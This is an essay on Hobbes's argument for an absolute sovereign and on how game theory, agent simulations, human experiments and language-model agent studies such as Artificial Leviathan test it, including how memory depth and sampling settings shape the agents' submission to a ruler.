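# Sovereigns and social contracts among language-model agents in a Hobbesian state of nature

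## Hobbes's argument and how language-model agents are used to test it

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) held that people without a government would live in a state of war, and that they could escape it only by submitting to a ruler with absolute power. He set out this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), after living through the English Civil War. Some researchers now test it in simulated worlds where characters, called agents, compete for limited food and land. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, makes each agent's decisions. No agent starts with authority over the others, and the researchers observe whether the agents form a government. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Artificial Leviathan* that nine such agents ended up under a single ruler. How much this result tells us about Hobbes's argument depends on what he claimed and on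 what such agents are.

### Why people without a government fight

Hobbes calls life without government the state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* defines it as a condition of entirely private judgement, in which each person decides what he needs and what others owe him, and no authority can settle a dispute and enforce its decision. Hobbes's argument that this condition is a war begins with a claim about equality in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, titled *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* in the Standard Ebooks edition. He grants that some people are stronger or quicker-witted than others, but says nobody is so far ahead as to be safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in mind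 than in body, and takes it as a sign of this that every man is content with his own share of wisdom. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so when two of them want something that only one can have, they become enemies.

Hobbes then derives three causes of quarrel. People attack out of competition, to gain what others have; out of diffidence, his word for distrust, to make themselves safe; and out of glory, to avenge slights as small as a word or a smile.

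In Hobbes's account, distrust is the cause of conflict that also draws in peaceable people, so war can break out even where most people want peace. Someone who plants a field or builds a house in the state of nature can expect others to come in force and take it, along with his liberty or his life, and the taker then faces the same danger from others. The reasonable response, Hobbes argues, is anticipation, which means striking first and mastering as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody left is powerful enough to be a threat. He adds that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. People who would gladly stay within modest limits cannot survive for long against them by defence alone, so they have to expand too.

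Hobbes defines war as the known readiness to fight, which lasts as long as people have no assurance of the contrary. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. A month without a raid may therefore still be a month of war. Much of the harm comes from work left undone, since nobody farms, builds or sails if someone else is likely to carry off the proceeds. Life is therefore "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". There is also no justice or property, because both need a law and a law needs someone to make it, so people have only what they can get, for as long as they can keep it.

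Hobbes expected readers to doubt a conclusion he had deduced from the passions, so he also offered evidence from experience. People lock their doors when they go to sleep, though they know that laws and armed officers protect them. Kings, who have no common power above them, keep forts on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. A country that falls into civil war gives some idea of how people live once a common power disappears. He also pointed to the peoples of America, who he believed had no government beyond the small family. But he did not believe that the whole world had ever lived this way at one time, and researchers cannot remove a real population's government to see what happens, so they use simulations to try to find out.

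Hobbes scholars still disagree about what causes war in the state of nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several explanations. People may be short-sighted and grab what they can now at the expense of their later interests. They may be perfectly rational and face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would do better if none attacked. Or people might keep the peace if it weren't for passions such as pride and envy, in everyone or in just a few. Anyone who builds a simulated state of nature takes a side in this dispute, knowingly or not, because they have to decide how much of the past the characters can consult, how much a raid gains them, and how greedy or proud they are.

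### Promises, and the agreement that makes a sovereign

People can escape the state of nature partly through their passions and partly through reason. Fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one by work incline them to peace, and reason suggests terms on which they could agree, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, he begins with the right of nature, each person's liberty to do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive. Since almost anything might turn out to be necessary in a war, this amounts to a right to everything, including other people's bodies. The first law of nature is to seek peace wherever there is hope of it. Where there is none, the right of nature leaves a person free to use every advantage of war. The second law is to lay down the right to everything, provided that others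 do so too, and to keep only as much liberty against others as one would allow them in return. Hobbes holds that nobody has a duty to give up this right alone, because doing so would make him prey to others.

Hobbes argues that people in the state of nature cannot secure peace simply by promising to leave one another alone, because they cannot rely on covenants. A covenant is a contract in which at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it. Suppose one farmer gives another a sack of grain today in return for a strip of land tomorrow. Once he has handed over the grain, he has only the other man's promise that he will get the land, and Hobbes thinks words too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger. So in the state of nature any reasonable suspicion voids the covenant, and whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". Even if both farmers are honest,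 mere suspicion gives each good reason to hold back his side of the exchange. A power over both that can force them to perform removes the grounds for suspicion, so whoever agreed to go first is then obliged to do so.

Hobbes argues in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that agreements need a power to enforce them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He also rejects other ways of gaining security. A small alliance gives none, because a few extra fighters on either side decide the outcome, and that tempts someone to attack. A large crowd does no better if each member follows his own judgement, since the members get in one another's way. An alliance for a single war breaks up when the common enemy has gone. Bees and ants live together without a government, but they do not compete for honour and they agree by nature. Agreement among people is artificial and needs a power to maintain it.

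Hobbes argues that the only remaining option is for everyone to give their power and strength to one man or one assembly. He imagines each person telling every other that he gives up his right to govern himself to this ruler, on condition that the other does the same. The central act is authorisation, by which each person accepts as his own whatever the ruler does for the common peace and safety. The ruler is then the sovereign, the rest are his subjects, and the group they form is a commonwealth, the "Leviathan" of the title. The sovereign can use everyone's strength to frighten people into keeping promises that they could not enforce in pairs.

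Hobbes deliberately makes the terms harsh. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, the covenant runs only among the subjects. The sovereign promises them nothing, so they can never depose him for breaking a promise. The majority chooses him, and those who voted against him must accept the choice or remain in the state of war, where anyone may destroy them without injustice. He makes the rules of property, judges disputes and commands the army, and Hobbes argues that each of these powers is useless without the others. Hobbes defends these terms by arguing that the worst any government can do to its people in general is hardly noticeable compared with a civil war. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* describes the choice as one between obeying an unaccountable sovereign and living in a condition that closely resembles civil war.

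### Conquest, protection and the right to resist

A sovereign can also arise without any general agreement. In a commonwealth by institution, people agree with one another on a ruler because they fear one another. In a commonwealth by acquisition, they submit to a conqueror who has their lives in his power, because they fear him. Hobbes maintains in chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, that whom they fear is the only difference between the two, and that the sovereign has the same rights in both.

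Hobbes treats surrender at sword-point as a binding agreement. He argues in chapter 14 that fear does not cancel a covenant. A man who promises an enemy a ransom for his life has received his life and owes the ransom. If fear did cancel covenants, no commonwealth would have a claim on its subjects, whether it was founded by mutual agreement or by force, since fear lies behind both kinds. But victory alone creates no duty, so a captive in chains owes his captor nothing and may escape or even kill him. The obligation begins when the loser promises obedience and the victor spares his life and trusts him with his bodily freedom. The master may then use all that the servant has, including the servant's own servants. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes adds that when a defeated king submits to a victor, the king's subjects owe their obedience to the victor too, so a conqueror can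 gain a whole people through the submission of its ruler.

Subjects obey the sovereign in exchange for protection. Their duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. When that power fails, they may defend themselves or seek protection from someone else. This holds however the sovereign came to power.

In Hobbes's account, subjects always keep the right to defend themselves against force. He reasons that people give up a right only for some good to themselves, and that nobody gains anything by letting an attacker kill him, so a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void. He observes that everyone already acts on this view, since armed men escort criminals to execution even though the criminals consented to the law that condemns them. In chapter 21 he concludes that a subject may refuse an order to kill or wound himself, to stand still while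 others attack him, or to go without food, air or medicine. A subject may not take up arms against the sovereign to save somebody else, because that would deprive the sovereign of the means to protect anyone. The sovereign does a subject no injustice by putting him to death, since the subject authorised all the sovereign's acts, but the condemned man still has the right to fight back.

Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, objected to this reservation and called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism". If each subject judges for himself whether the sovereign still protects him, the private judgement that made the state of nature dangerous returns. Some recent commentators, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regard this as the theory's fatal weakness, and the question is still open.

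### What a language-model agent is

Hobbes based his argument on people's passions and reasoning, so a simulation of it needs something to stand in for people. Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, argued that artificial agents fit Hobbes's picture of human nature strikingly well, and used programs that learn by trial and reward. A language model instead learns to continue a text by training on a very large body of human writing. It assigns a probability to every possible next word (or fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It has no hunger and owns no land, but its replies draw on what people have written about hunger, land and power, almost certainly including *Leviathan* and a good deal of commentary on it.

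In this field, an agent is a language model plus a program that repeatedly prompts it for one character's next move. Dai and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for every agent, so the characters differ only in the information the program gives the model about each one.

The text that the program sends is the prompt, which the experimenter writes in advance with gaps for the current facts. In this experiment, every prompt describes the world and the character's circumstances, then sets out the decision at hand, such as what to do today or how to respond to a robber. It also gives the character's temperament, partly as numbers, including a score for aggressiveness, and partly as a description of what the character wants: survival and pleasure, peace for the sake of long-term survival, and social status. The experimenter can therefore specify competition, distrust and glory, the motives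 that Hobbes found in human nature.

The model retains nothing between requests. An agent's memory is a log that the program keeps and copies into the prompt, and the experimenter sets the memory depth, which is the number of past events the log shows. Dai and colleagues set it to the latest 30 events the agent took part in, each described in a sentence or two of plain English. An entry might record that the agent farmed on day 2 and gained a certain amount of food, or that it tried to rob agent 4, met resistance and lost. Once an event drops out of the log, it can influence later decisions only through its lasting effects, such as a smaller stock of land.

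An agent must choose its reply from a fixed list of actions. Each day it can farm, trade, rob or donate, and if another agent tries to rob it, it can resist or concede. It cannot call a meeting, propose a law or vote, because the experimenters did not include those options.

The program then works out the result. Dai and colleagues print one exchange in which agent 0 offers agent 1 a unit of land for a unit of food and gives the reason that it wants to increase its food supply. The program puts the offer into a prompt for agent 1, the model returns a rejection, and both agents' stocks stay the same. The program records each such interaction in both agents' logs. If an agent tries to rob another and the victim resists, the program draws the winner at random, with odds that favour the stronger side. The same model also generates the reason given for each move, so the reason may or may not explain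 the choice.

Sampling picks the next word using the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose the model gives the next word a 50% chance of being "rob", 30% "farm", 15% "trade" and 5% "donate". A setting called top-p restricts the choice to the most likely words whose probabilities together reach p. With top-p at 1, all four words are possible. At 0.75, only "rob" and "farm" remain, with their chances scaled up to 62.5% and 37.5%, and at 0.4 the answer is always "rob". Because sampling and the program's own draws are both random, two runs (complete simulations from start to end) can come out differently under identical settings, so researchers repeat them.

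Dai and colleagues treat memory depth as the Hobbesian faculty that preserves fear, trust and reputation between encounters, and top-p as a control on reason, because they take a reasoning person to act predictably and consider consequences. Memory depth is a fair stand-in for memory, but top-p is a looser one for reason, since an agent that robs every time is perfectly predictable and may be quite unreasonable.

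The experimenters, the model and the program each play a part in concession, a robbed agent's choice not to fight. The experimenters write in the prompt that an agent that concedes will become the robber's subordinate permanently and can expect protection in return. The model, given a particular robber and log, returns "concede" or "resist". If it concedes, the program records the bond, makes it permanent and, if the robber later submits to another agent, transfers the subordinate to that new superior.

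## Earlier tests: game theory, rule-based agents, learning agents and human volunteers

Researchers studied how people might leave a state of nature long before they could use language models to simulate one. Philosophers turned Hobbes's argument into small games that a reader can solve by hand. Social scientists and programmers wrote simulations, some with fixed rules and some with agents that learn, and economists ran experiments in which they gave students money and let them steal from one another. These results can be compared with those of Dai and colleagues, whose language-model agents ended up under a single ruler.

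### Attack or refrain

Two hypothetical farmers, Ann and Ben, live side by side with no government. Each must choose whether to attack the other or refrain, without knowing what the other has chosen. The table gives each farmer's score, or payoff, for every outcome, with Ann's first.

| | Ben refrains | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

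If Ben refrains, Ann gets 4 by attacking him and 3 by leaving him alone. If Ben attacks, she gets 1 by fighting and 0 by standing still. She does better by attacking in both cases, and so does Ben, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because Ann would gain by attacking Ben even if she were certain he was peaceful. A ruler can stop the fighting by changing the payoffs. If he takes 2 points from anyone who attacks, Ann gets 2 for attacking if Ben refrains and −1 if he attacks, so she does better to refrain whatever Ben does.

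If a surprise attack pays 2 instead of 4, perhaps because raiding ruins part of the crop, peace is the best outcome for both farmers, and Ann has a reason to attack only if she expects Ben to. If she thinks he will attack with probability q, refraining earns her 3(1 − q) on average and attacking earns her 2(1 − q) + q, or 2 − q. Refraining is therefore better when q is below one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Long traces the second name to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post.

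Peace and war are both stable in an assurance game, because each farmer does whatever she thinks the other will probably do. Ann may know that Ben wants peace and still have to attack, because she suspects that he doubts her and will strike first. So distrust alone can cause a war between two people who both prefer peace.

Less distrust is enough to make attacking the better choice if the victim of a surprise attack has more to lose. Suppose a farmer caught off guard is killed, and his payoff is −4 instead of 0. Refraining now earns 3 − 7q and attacking still earns 2 − q, so Ann should refrain only if she thinks q, the chance of an attack, is below one in six. Hobbes thought people fear violent death most, which would make the threshold low.

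### Which game Hobbes described

David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) helped make the prisoner's dilemma a standard way to read Hobbes. But Gauthier also considered people who look further ahead, and Long reads him as treating their long-term situation as an assurance game, though Gauthier did not use that term.

Repetition can turn one game into the other. Suppose Ann and Ben play the original table, with 4 for a surprise attack, and after each round there is an even chance that they will meet again, so they play two rounds on average. Each either attacks every time or refrains until the other attacks and fights from then on. Two farmers who refrain earn an average of 6 each in total. A farmer who attacks a peaceful neighbour earns 4 at once and an average of 1 from the war that follows, for a total of 5, while the neighbour earns 1. Two who attack from the start earn 2 each.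 Refraining is now the better choice if the other farmer also refrains, and the threshold is again one half.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that the stag hunt is the better model of the social contract, partly because of this effect. Michael Moehler, whom Long quotes, concluded that a sovereign in an assurance game doesn't need to change the game and only has to assure people that the others will keep the peace too. Such a sovereign might manage with much less than the unlimited powers Hobbes gave him.

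In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), Gregory Kavka divided people into dominators, who want power over others for its own sake, and moderates, who want it only for safety. Moderates cannot tell who the dominators are, so striking first may be the most reasonable thing for them to do. If one in ten people in the assurance game is a dominator, Ann, a moderate, should still refrain if she thinks there is less than a 44% chance that a fellow moderate will attack out of fear. If the payoff for being caught off guard is −4, that figure drops to about 7%. With that payoff and one dominator in five, she should attack even if she trusts every other moderate completely.

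Jean Hampton's *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) addresses a puzzle about how the war could end. People in the state of nature cannot agree on a sovereign if they cannot keep agreements, but it is unclear why they would need one if they can. Hampton argued that war breaks out because enough people are too short-sighted to see that cooperation would benefit them over time. She also argued that choosing a ruler, unlike keeping a promise, is a coordination problem, similar to deciding which side of the road to drive on except that people prefer different outcomes.

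Suppose Ann would like her brother to rule and Ben would like his. Each gives a payoff of 3 to rule by their own candidate, 2 to rule by the other's and 1 to continued war. Once most people have settled on Ben's brother, Ann gains nothing by holding out for hers, so she can accept him without trusting anyone to make a sacrifice. A vote is enough to choose the ruler. But the ruler's power then lasts only as long as people find obedience worthwhile, so Hampton concluded that Hobbes could not derive a truly absolute sovereign from self-interested people.

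### Bandits and tribute

Two-player games leave out how anyone becomes strong enough to rule. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson gave an explanation that needs no agreement. Under anarchy, roving bandits take whatever they find, and people who expect to lose everything stop producing. Suppose a valley grows 100 sacks of grain if nobody steals, 60 if farmers expect to lose half, and none if they expect to lose it all. A roving bandit gets 100 sacks once. Olson's "stationary bandit", who settles in the valley, keeps his rivals out and takes half, gets 30 every year. He also has a reason to protect the farmers. If he spends 5 sacks on guards and the harvest rises by 20, he gets 10 more. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but suppressed thieves, and whose subjects apparently preferred him to roving bandits.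 The argument works only if the bandit expects to stay. If he thinks he will soon lose power, he does better to take everything now.

In a simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, such domination could arise from repeated extortion. *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors* (Axelrod, 1995) describes ten actors, which stand for small states, sitting in a circle so that each has two neighbours. Each begins with between 300 and 500 units of wealth and gains 20 more a year. Every year the program picks three actors at random and gives each a chance to demand tribute from another. The target can either fight or pay 250 units, or all it has if it owns less. In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other side's wealth, so the poorer side loses more, but neither loses territory.

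The actors follow fixed rules. A demander looks for a victim that is weak but worth robbing. It scores each one by multiplying the payment the victim could make by the proportion by which the victim is poorer than the demander. An actor with 600 units gives a neighbour with 500 a score of about 42 and one with 200 a score of about 133, so it would choose the poorer neighbour. The target pays or fights, depending on which would lose it less. The neighbour with 200 units would lose all of them by paying and only 150 by fighting, so it fights. A lone target with 250 units or more pays only if the side against it has more than 1,000.

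Such a large force usually requires allies, which actors gain through what Axelrod called commitment. Commitment between any two actors starts at zero. It rises by ten percentage points when one pays tribute to the other or when they fight on the same side, and falls by the same amount when they fight on opposite sides. When a war breaks out nearby, an actor joins the side to which it is more committed and contributes a percentage of its wealth equal to that commitment. Allies must be next to one another on the circle, so an actor can reach a distant victim only if everyone in between joins it.

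In the first simulated history, actor 5 demanded tribute from actor 4 in year 9, and actor 4 fought but suffered greater losses than it inflicted. Now weaker, actor 4 paid a year later. With actor 4's support, actor 5 then got tribute from actor 3, and in year 14 all three fought actor 2 together. This resembles what Hobbes called anticipation, although Axelrod's actors want wealth rather than safety. In another history, the actors had only weak ties to their neighbours by year 25, but by year 50 they had split into two clusters, with strong commitments within each and none between them.

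Axelrod counted a cluster as a new political actor if it controlled its members with little rebellion, acted together in war, protected its weak members and won recognition from outsiders. He concluded that clusters could largely meet these tests, and offered the model as proof that simple local rules can produce something like a state. He did not claim that a single ruler usually emerged. Five simulated histories with identical settings differed widely. One had three wealthy actors and a collapse in total wealth around year 900. Another had four wealthy actors, no fights after year 200 and steady growth.

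Axelrod also built an important part of the result into the rules. He made actors that pay tribute more loyal to the actor that robbed them, reasoning that a tributary falls partly under its patron's control. A model in which victims bore grudges might have produced different groups. Dai and colleagues make a stronger assumption of this kind by treating a single concession as permanent submission. In Axelrod's simulation, an actor has to pay another actor or fight alongside it ten times to become fully committed, and the tie weakens if the two end up on opposite sides.

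### A sovereign for learning agents

Axelrod's actors never changed their rules. Long used agents that learned by Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every reward. He put four of them in the corners of a board of sixteen squares. On its turn, an agent moves one square, claims it and collects a point for each square it owns. If it moves onto another agent's square, it gets 10 extra points and the owner loses 25. An invasion therefore benefits the invader but lowers the group's total by 15 points. In a first trial, the agents did hardly better than agents that moved at random, and they kept invading one another.

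Long then added three mechanisms from Hobbes. To reduce distrust, he let every agent learn from each move as if it had made the move itself. He also gave the agents a regular vote on whether to "defer" to a sovereign. If more than half voted for it, the program made all of them, including those that had voted against, stay on their own land and farm until the next vote. Finally, the sovereign gave each agent a bonus when a vote succeeded, and agents that had voted to defer lost 10 points when it failed. Long lists the bonus as 10 points in his description of the design but 15 in his account of the runs.

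He ran the game three times for 250,000 steps. The agents with the Hobbesian mechanisms soon learned to defer almost every time, and invasions fell to zero. The ordinary learners improved slowly and unevenly, and their combined score only occasionally rose above zero.

This result is weaker evidence for Hobbes than it may seem. Long's sovereign is part of the program, so it cannot take land for itself or favour one agent over another, and it never loses the power to enforce peace. The agents only learn to accept it, and accepting it stops invasions and earns them a bonus. The comparison was also uneven, since the ordinary learners received the same bonus when a vote succeeded but Long did not let them learn from it. He tested the three mechanisms only together, so the experiment cannot show how much the sovereign contributed and how much came from agents learning from one another's moves.

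Long also used the game to examine whether Hobbes's state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. He paired agents that had learned to cooperate with agents that had learned to invade, and also paired each type with its own kind. In the one trial he reports in full, two cooperators earned 0.459 each on a scaled measure, only slightly more than the 0.455 earned by each of two invaders. An invader earned 0.446 against a cooperator, which earned 0.426. These are assurance-game payoffs, and with them an agent does better to cooperate only if it thinks the chance of meeting an invader is below about 31%. About two-thirds of fifteen trials produced assurance games. Long concludes more broadly that the type of game depends on how much an invader gains compared with how much the victim loses. He set both numbers himself, so his results cannot show which game Hobbes's people would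 have played.

### Students in a Hobbesian jungle

Human volunteers bring their own motives to an experiment, so the researcher doesn't have to specify them. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2009), Smith, Skarbek and Wilson adapted the design of Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson's *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles* (2008). They recruited 72 students at George Mason University and divided them into twelve sessions of six. The players sat at separate computers and did not know who the others were.

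Each player began with 19 to 29 units, and those who did better in a short quiz got more. Each unit earned $0.00077 a second in real money unless the player turned it into attack or defence. The chance that an attack succeeded was the attacker's attack units divided by the sum of those units and the target's defence units. One attack unit therefore had a one-in-three chance against two defence units, and an attack on an undefended player always succeeded. A successful attacker took one unit from the target. After any attack, the attacker had to wait 20 seconds before trying again. Sessions lasted 40 minutes, but players didn't know when they would end.

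If nobody had attacked or defended, a player with an average number of units would have earned $44.35. The players earned $14.50 on average, so they lost about two-thirds of the possible income to fighting and preparing for it.

Powell and Wilson's players could not talk. Smith and colleagues added a public chat, since earlier experiments had found that people cooperate more when they can communicate, and let players give units to one another. In six of the twelve sessions they let players form groups. Members of a group pooled their defence automatically, could lend one another attack units and had a private chat. The idea came from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people without a government would form protective associations, and that the strongest would eventually absorb the others. Smith and colleagues expected that groups would increase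 cooperation and that one group would take in everyone.

Neither prediction held. The researchers measured efficiency as the average share of all units that were earning money during a session. It was 27.7% in the sessions with groups and 35.1% in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual sessions varied far more. Without groups, two sessions reached 60.6% and 88.2%, while the other four stayed between 11.6% and 21.8%. With groups, only one session exceeded 50%, at 51.4%.

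Chat made no measurable difference either. The six sessions without groups were about as efficient on average as Powell and Wilson's eight silent sessions, all of which fell between the best and worst results of the sessions with chat.

Players escaped plunder in four of the twelve sessions, eventually using every unit to earn money. Two of the four sessions had groups. In all four, somebody kept urging the others to stop attacking, and they agreed. In one session without groups, a player proposed that everyone put their units into earning, and another suggested how to enforce it: "if someone gets greedy everyone else will just steal from them". In the most efficient session, a player who broke the truce immediately lost a unit to his victim, and nobody attacked again. The players in that session also argued about fairness, and many gave back what they had stolen.

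One session with groups escaped when two rival groups of three negotiated in the public chat. A player asked the other side to withdraw its attack units as a sign of good faith, and both groups gradually withdrew theirs. The other escape came closest to conquest. One group coordinated its attacks well and plundered the rest heavily, then halfway through the session one of its leaders proposed a truce and invited the other players to join. Two of the three outsiders accepted, and the last followed later. But the leader gained no right to command anyone, and every member was free to leave.

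In one session without groups, a single player prevented a truce by refusing to commit to it, even though the other five wanted one and pleaded with him. In another session, all six players joined the same group just over halfway through but went on robbing one another as often as before. The rules allowed members to attack each other, and the group's pooled defence did not protect them from one another. The players had formed an association without giving anyone the power to keep peace within it, a problem Hobbes would have recognised.

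Smith and colleagues suspected that groups made things worse by encouraging players to think in terms of "us" and "them". Players used "they" or "them" about ten times a session with groups and about twice without. In all six sessions without groups, someone pointed out that everyone would gain by leaving their units to earn, but this happened in only half of the sessions with groups. The word count is weak evidence, since players who can see rival groups on the screen have more reason to say "they". The difference in how often someone pointed out the shared gain is stronger evidence, though there were only six sessions of each kind. In the version published in 2012, Smith and colleagues still concluded that groups did not increase cooperation and might have increased conflict.

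No session produced a sovereign, but the rules made one unlikely. The instructions forbade players to threaten each other or discuss side payments, and anyone who did so would forfeit their earnings. A strong player therefore could not openly offer a weaker one protection in return for tribute, and no player could make a binding promise to obey. The experiment is good evidence that some small groups of people can end plunder by agreement, without a ruler, but much weaker evidence about whether they would submit to a conqueror if the rules allowed it.

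### Bosses and kings

Other volunteers faced a ruler from the start. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) tested how cooperation changes when one player has more power than the rest. Their games last one round and have four players, who each start with $10. Every dollar a player gives to a common fund becomes $3, which all four share equally, so the giver gets back 75 cents and the group gains $2. Each player leaves with $30 if everyone gives everything, and with $10 if nobody gives. In the basic version, all four decide at the same time.

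In the second version, three players, called workers, choose first. The fourth, the boss, sees their choices and then decides how much to give. In the third version, the last player is a king, who can also take any part of the tripled fund for himself. If the other three, called peasants, give all their money, the fund holds $90. If the king also gives his $10, all four get $30. If he keeps it and takes nothing from the fund, he gets $32.50 and the peasants get $22.50 each. But he can also take the whole $90 and leave with $100, while the peasants get nothing. If they expect this, they will give nothing, and everyone will end up with $10.

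Cox and colleagues paired each of these games with one in which players decide how much to take from a common pool of $120. The possible allocations and payoffs are the same as in the matching game, so a player who cares only about money should behave the same way in both. The comparison tests whether people respond differently to a ruler who takes from a shared stock than to one who takes what others have contributed. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (2013), by the same researchers and Vjollca Sadiraj, reports results for three such pairs. When all players had equal power, the two kinds of game were about equally efficient. When power was unequal, players did significantly worse with the common pool than with the matching fund. Borah (2026) has since adapted the common-pool games for language models in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*.

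Like Hobbes's sovereign, the king is not bound to respect his subjects' property. Hobbes thought this tolerable partly because a monarch's wealth depends on that of his subjects. A king who rules for one round lacks this reason for restraint because he has no future income to protect, and his subjects cannot punish or replace him. In Olson's terms, he is a roving bandit. The game therefore shows absolute power at its most dangerous, and cannot test whether a ruler who expected to collect from the same people for years would treat them better.

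## Effects of memory, sampling and wording

Dai and colleagues ran their standard simulation four times, and each time all nine agents ended up under one ruler. To test how much this result depended on the setup, they changed one setting at a time and ran the simulation three times with each new value. They varied how much the agents remember, how the model samples its words, the agents' character traits, the number of agents and the text of the prompt. Changes to memory and sampling made the most difference.

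### Memory

Dai and colleagues cut the agents' logs from the standard 30 events to 20, 10, and finally a single day, so that an agent knew only what had happened to it the day before. They could not go far above 30 because GPT-3.5 Turbo limits prompt length. A commonwealth, the state in which all nine agents are under one ruler, formed on day 21 in the standard run they describe in detail, but took more than 90 days on average with a one-day memory. Agents with shorter memories also robbed more and farmed slightly less before they began to concede.

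The delay follows from the instructions to a robbed agent, which make conceding the right choice only after many losses to the same robber. The model can count only the losses in the log, and a rough calculation suggests there are few. An agent takes part in nearly two events a day, its own action and, on average, almost one aimed at it by another agent, so thirty events go back a little over two weeks. Early in the simulation about 60% of actions are robberies, so if robbers chose victims evenly, each of the eight other agents would rob a given agent about once in 13 days. A log of 30 events would then hold about one robbery by the same agent, and a log of ten would usually hold none. Even the standard log is barely long enough for "many" losses to one robber, so either robbers kept returning to the same victims or the model conceded sooner than its instructions required.

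Agents with a one-day memory can rarely meet the condition for conceding. Dai and colleagues report that these agents forgot their losses and kept attacking until they ran out of resources and had to submit.

Dai and colleagues later revised the paper, and the new version gives a correlation of −0.38 between memory depth and the number of days to a commonwealth over 83 runs, so agents with longer memories tended to form one sooner. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but memory depth accounts for only about 15% of the variation between runs. The correlation may also wrongly suggest a gradual effect. There were only three runs at each altered depth, so most of the 83 presumably had the standard 30 events, and a few very slow runs with one-day memories could account for much of the correlation.

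In another variation, Dai and colleagues erased an agent's log whenever it changed from superior to subordinate or the other way round. A commonwealth then took 36 days to form instead of 21. This fits the same explanation, since a new superior with an empty log has no defeats to remember and so no reason to submit to a rival. Agents accept more trades after a concession, and erasing the logs made this increase about one and a half times as large as in the standard runs, perhaps because the agents had forgotten who robbed them.

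### Sampling and "intelligence"

Dai and colleagues varied top-p, which restricts the model to its more likely words. In separate runs they varied temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable as it increases. They gave each agent a random value that stayed fixed throughout the run. Top-p averaged 0.5 in one set of runs and 0.91 in the other, and temperature, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged 1 in one set and 1.43 in the other.

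The first version of the paper calls top-p "intelligence". Dai and colleagues reasoned that the model's most likely answer is often its most intelligent one, and they tried to write prompts that would make this true more often than not. On this view, an agent that gives its most likely answer more consistently is more intelligent. The revised version calls the setting "behavioral predictability", which is a better name because top-p affects how consistently an agent gives the model's most likely answer, not how good that answer is. It can represent steadiness or random error in a person's choices, but not foresight.

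With top-p at 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted, and they took longer to form a commonwealth or never formed one. Dai and colleagues suggest that farming and trading are much less attractive to rational agents in this world. That is hard to accept, because robbery only moves food between agents. The nine agents start with 18 units of food in total and eat nine a day, so if nobody farms, the food runs out after two days. The prompt directs an agent with less than one unit to rob next, and a model that always gives its most likely answer may keep following that instruction. Dai and colleagues also say that a commonwealth might have formed if they could have afforded longer runs.

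Low top-p also makes concession rarer. A robbed agent can either resist or concede, and at a top-p of 0.5 the model always gives the more likely answer. If the model assigns 90% probability to resisting and 10% to conceding, the agent never concedes at 0.5, however often others rob it. At a top-p of 1, it concedes about once in ten robberies and has a 65% chance of conceding at least once in ten. A concession is permanent, so the unlikely answer has to come up only once. The agents may therefore reach a commonwealth partly because the model sometimes gives an unlikely answer.

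At the loosest sampling settings, some answers were nonsense. Agents chose to "party" or to "inherit", neither of which was on the list of actions, and one explained that it was inheriting land and food from its previous self. Dai and colleagues associate these answers with low intelligence, but they also say that intelligence was 1 in every run that did not vary it. If that number is the top-p value, the standard runs used the loosest possible setting, which by their account gives the least intelligent agents. Those runs should then have produced at least as much nonsense as runs with a top-p slightly below 1. The nonsense more likely came from the runs with a raised temperature, because a temperature of 1.43 would increase a word's probability from 5% to about 9% in a typical choice between four words.

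### Traits, population and prompt design

Dai and colleagues also varied the average and spread of the agents' aggressiveness and covetousness, two traits that the prompt gives as numbers. This had only a weak effect on behaviour. They suggest that language models may not respond much to individual words or phrases, but the numbers themselves may be the cause. The prompt gives a range of −1 to 1 for aggressiveness and 1.1 to 1.6 for covetousness. In the first version, the program draws both traits from bell curves that put about a third of the aggressiveness values and more than nine in ten of the covetousness values outside these ranges. Unless the program trimmed the values, many agents had scores that made no sense given the ranges in their prompt.

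Strength differs from the other traits because the program uses it to work out who wins a fight. Dai and colleagues varied only its spread, since only the difference in strength between two fighters matters. In three other runs, they drew the traits from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve, and all three produced a commonwealth.

In tests with five, nine and 15 agents, group size was not strongly linked to how often agents farmed, traded or robbed. Nine agents need eight concessions to unite, each by an agent that has no superior yet, and 15 need 14, but a larger group also has more robberies each day in which such an agent might concede.

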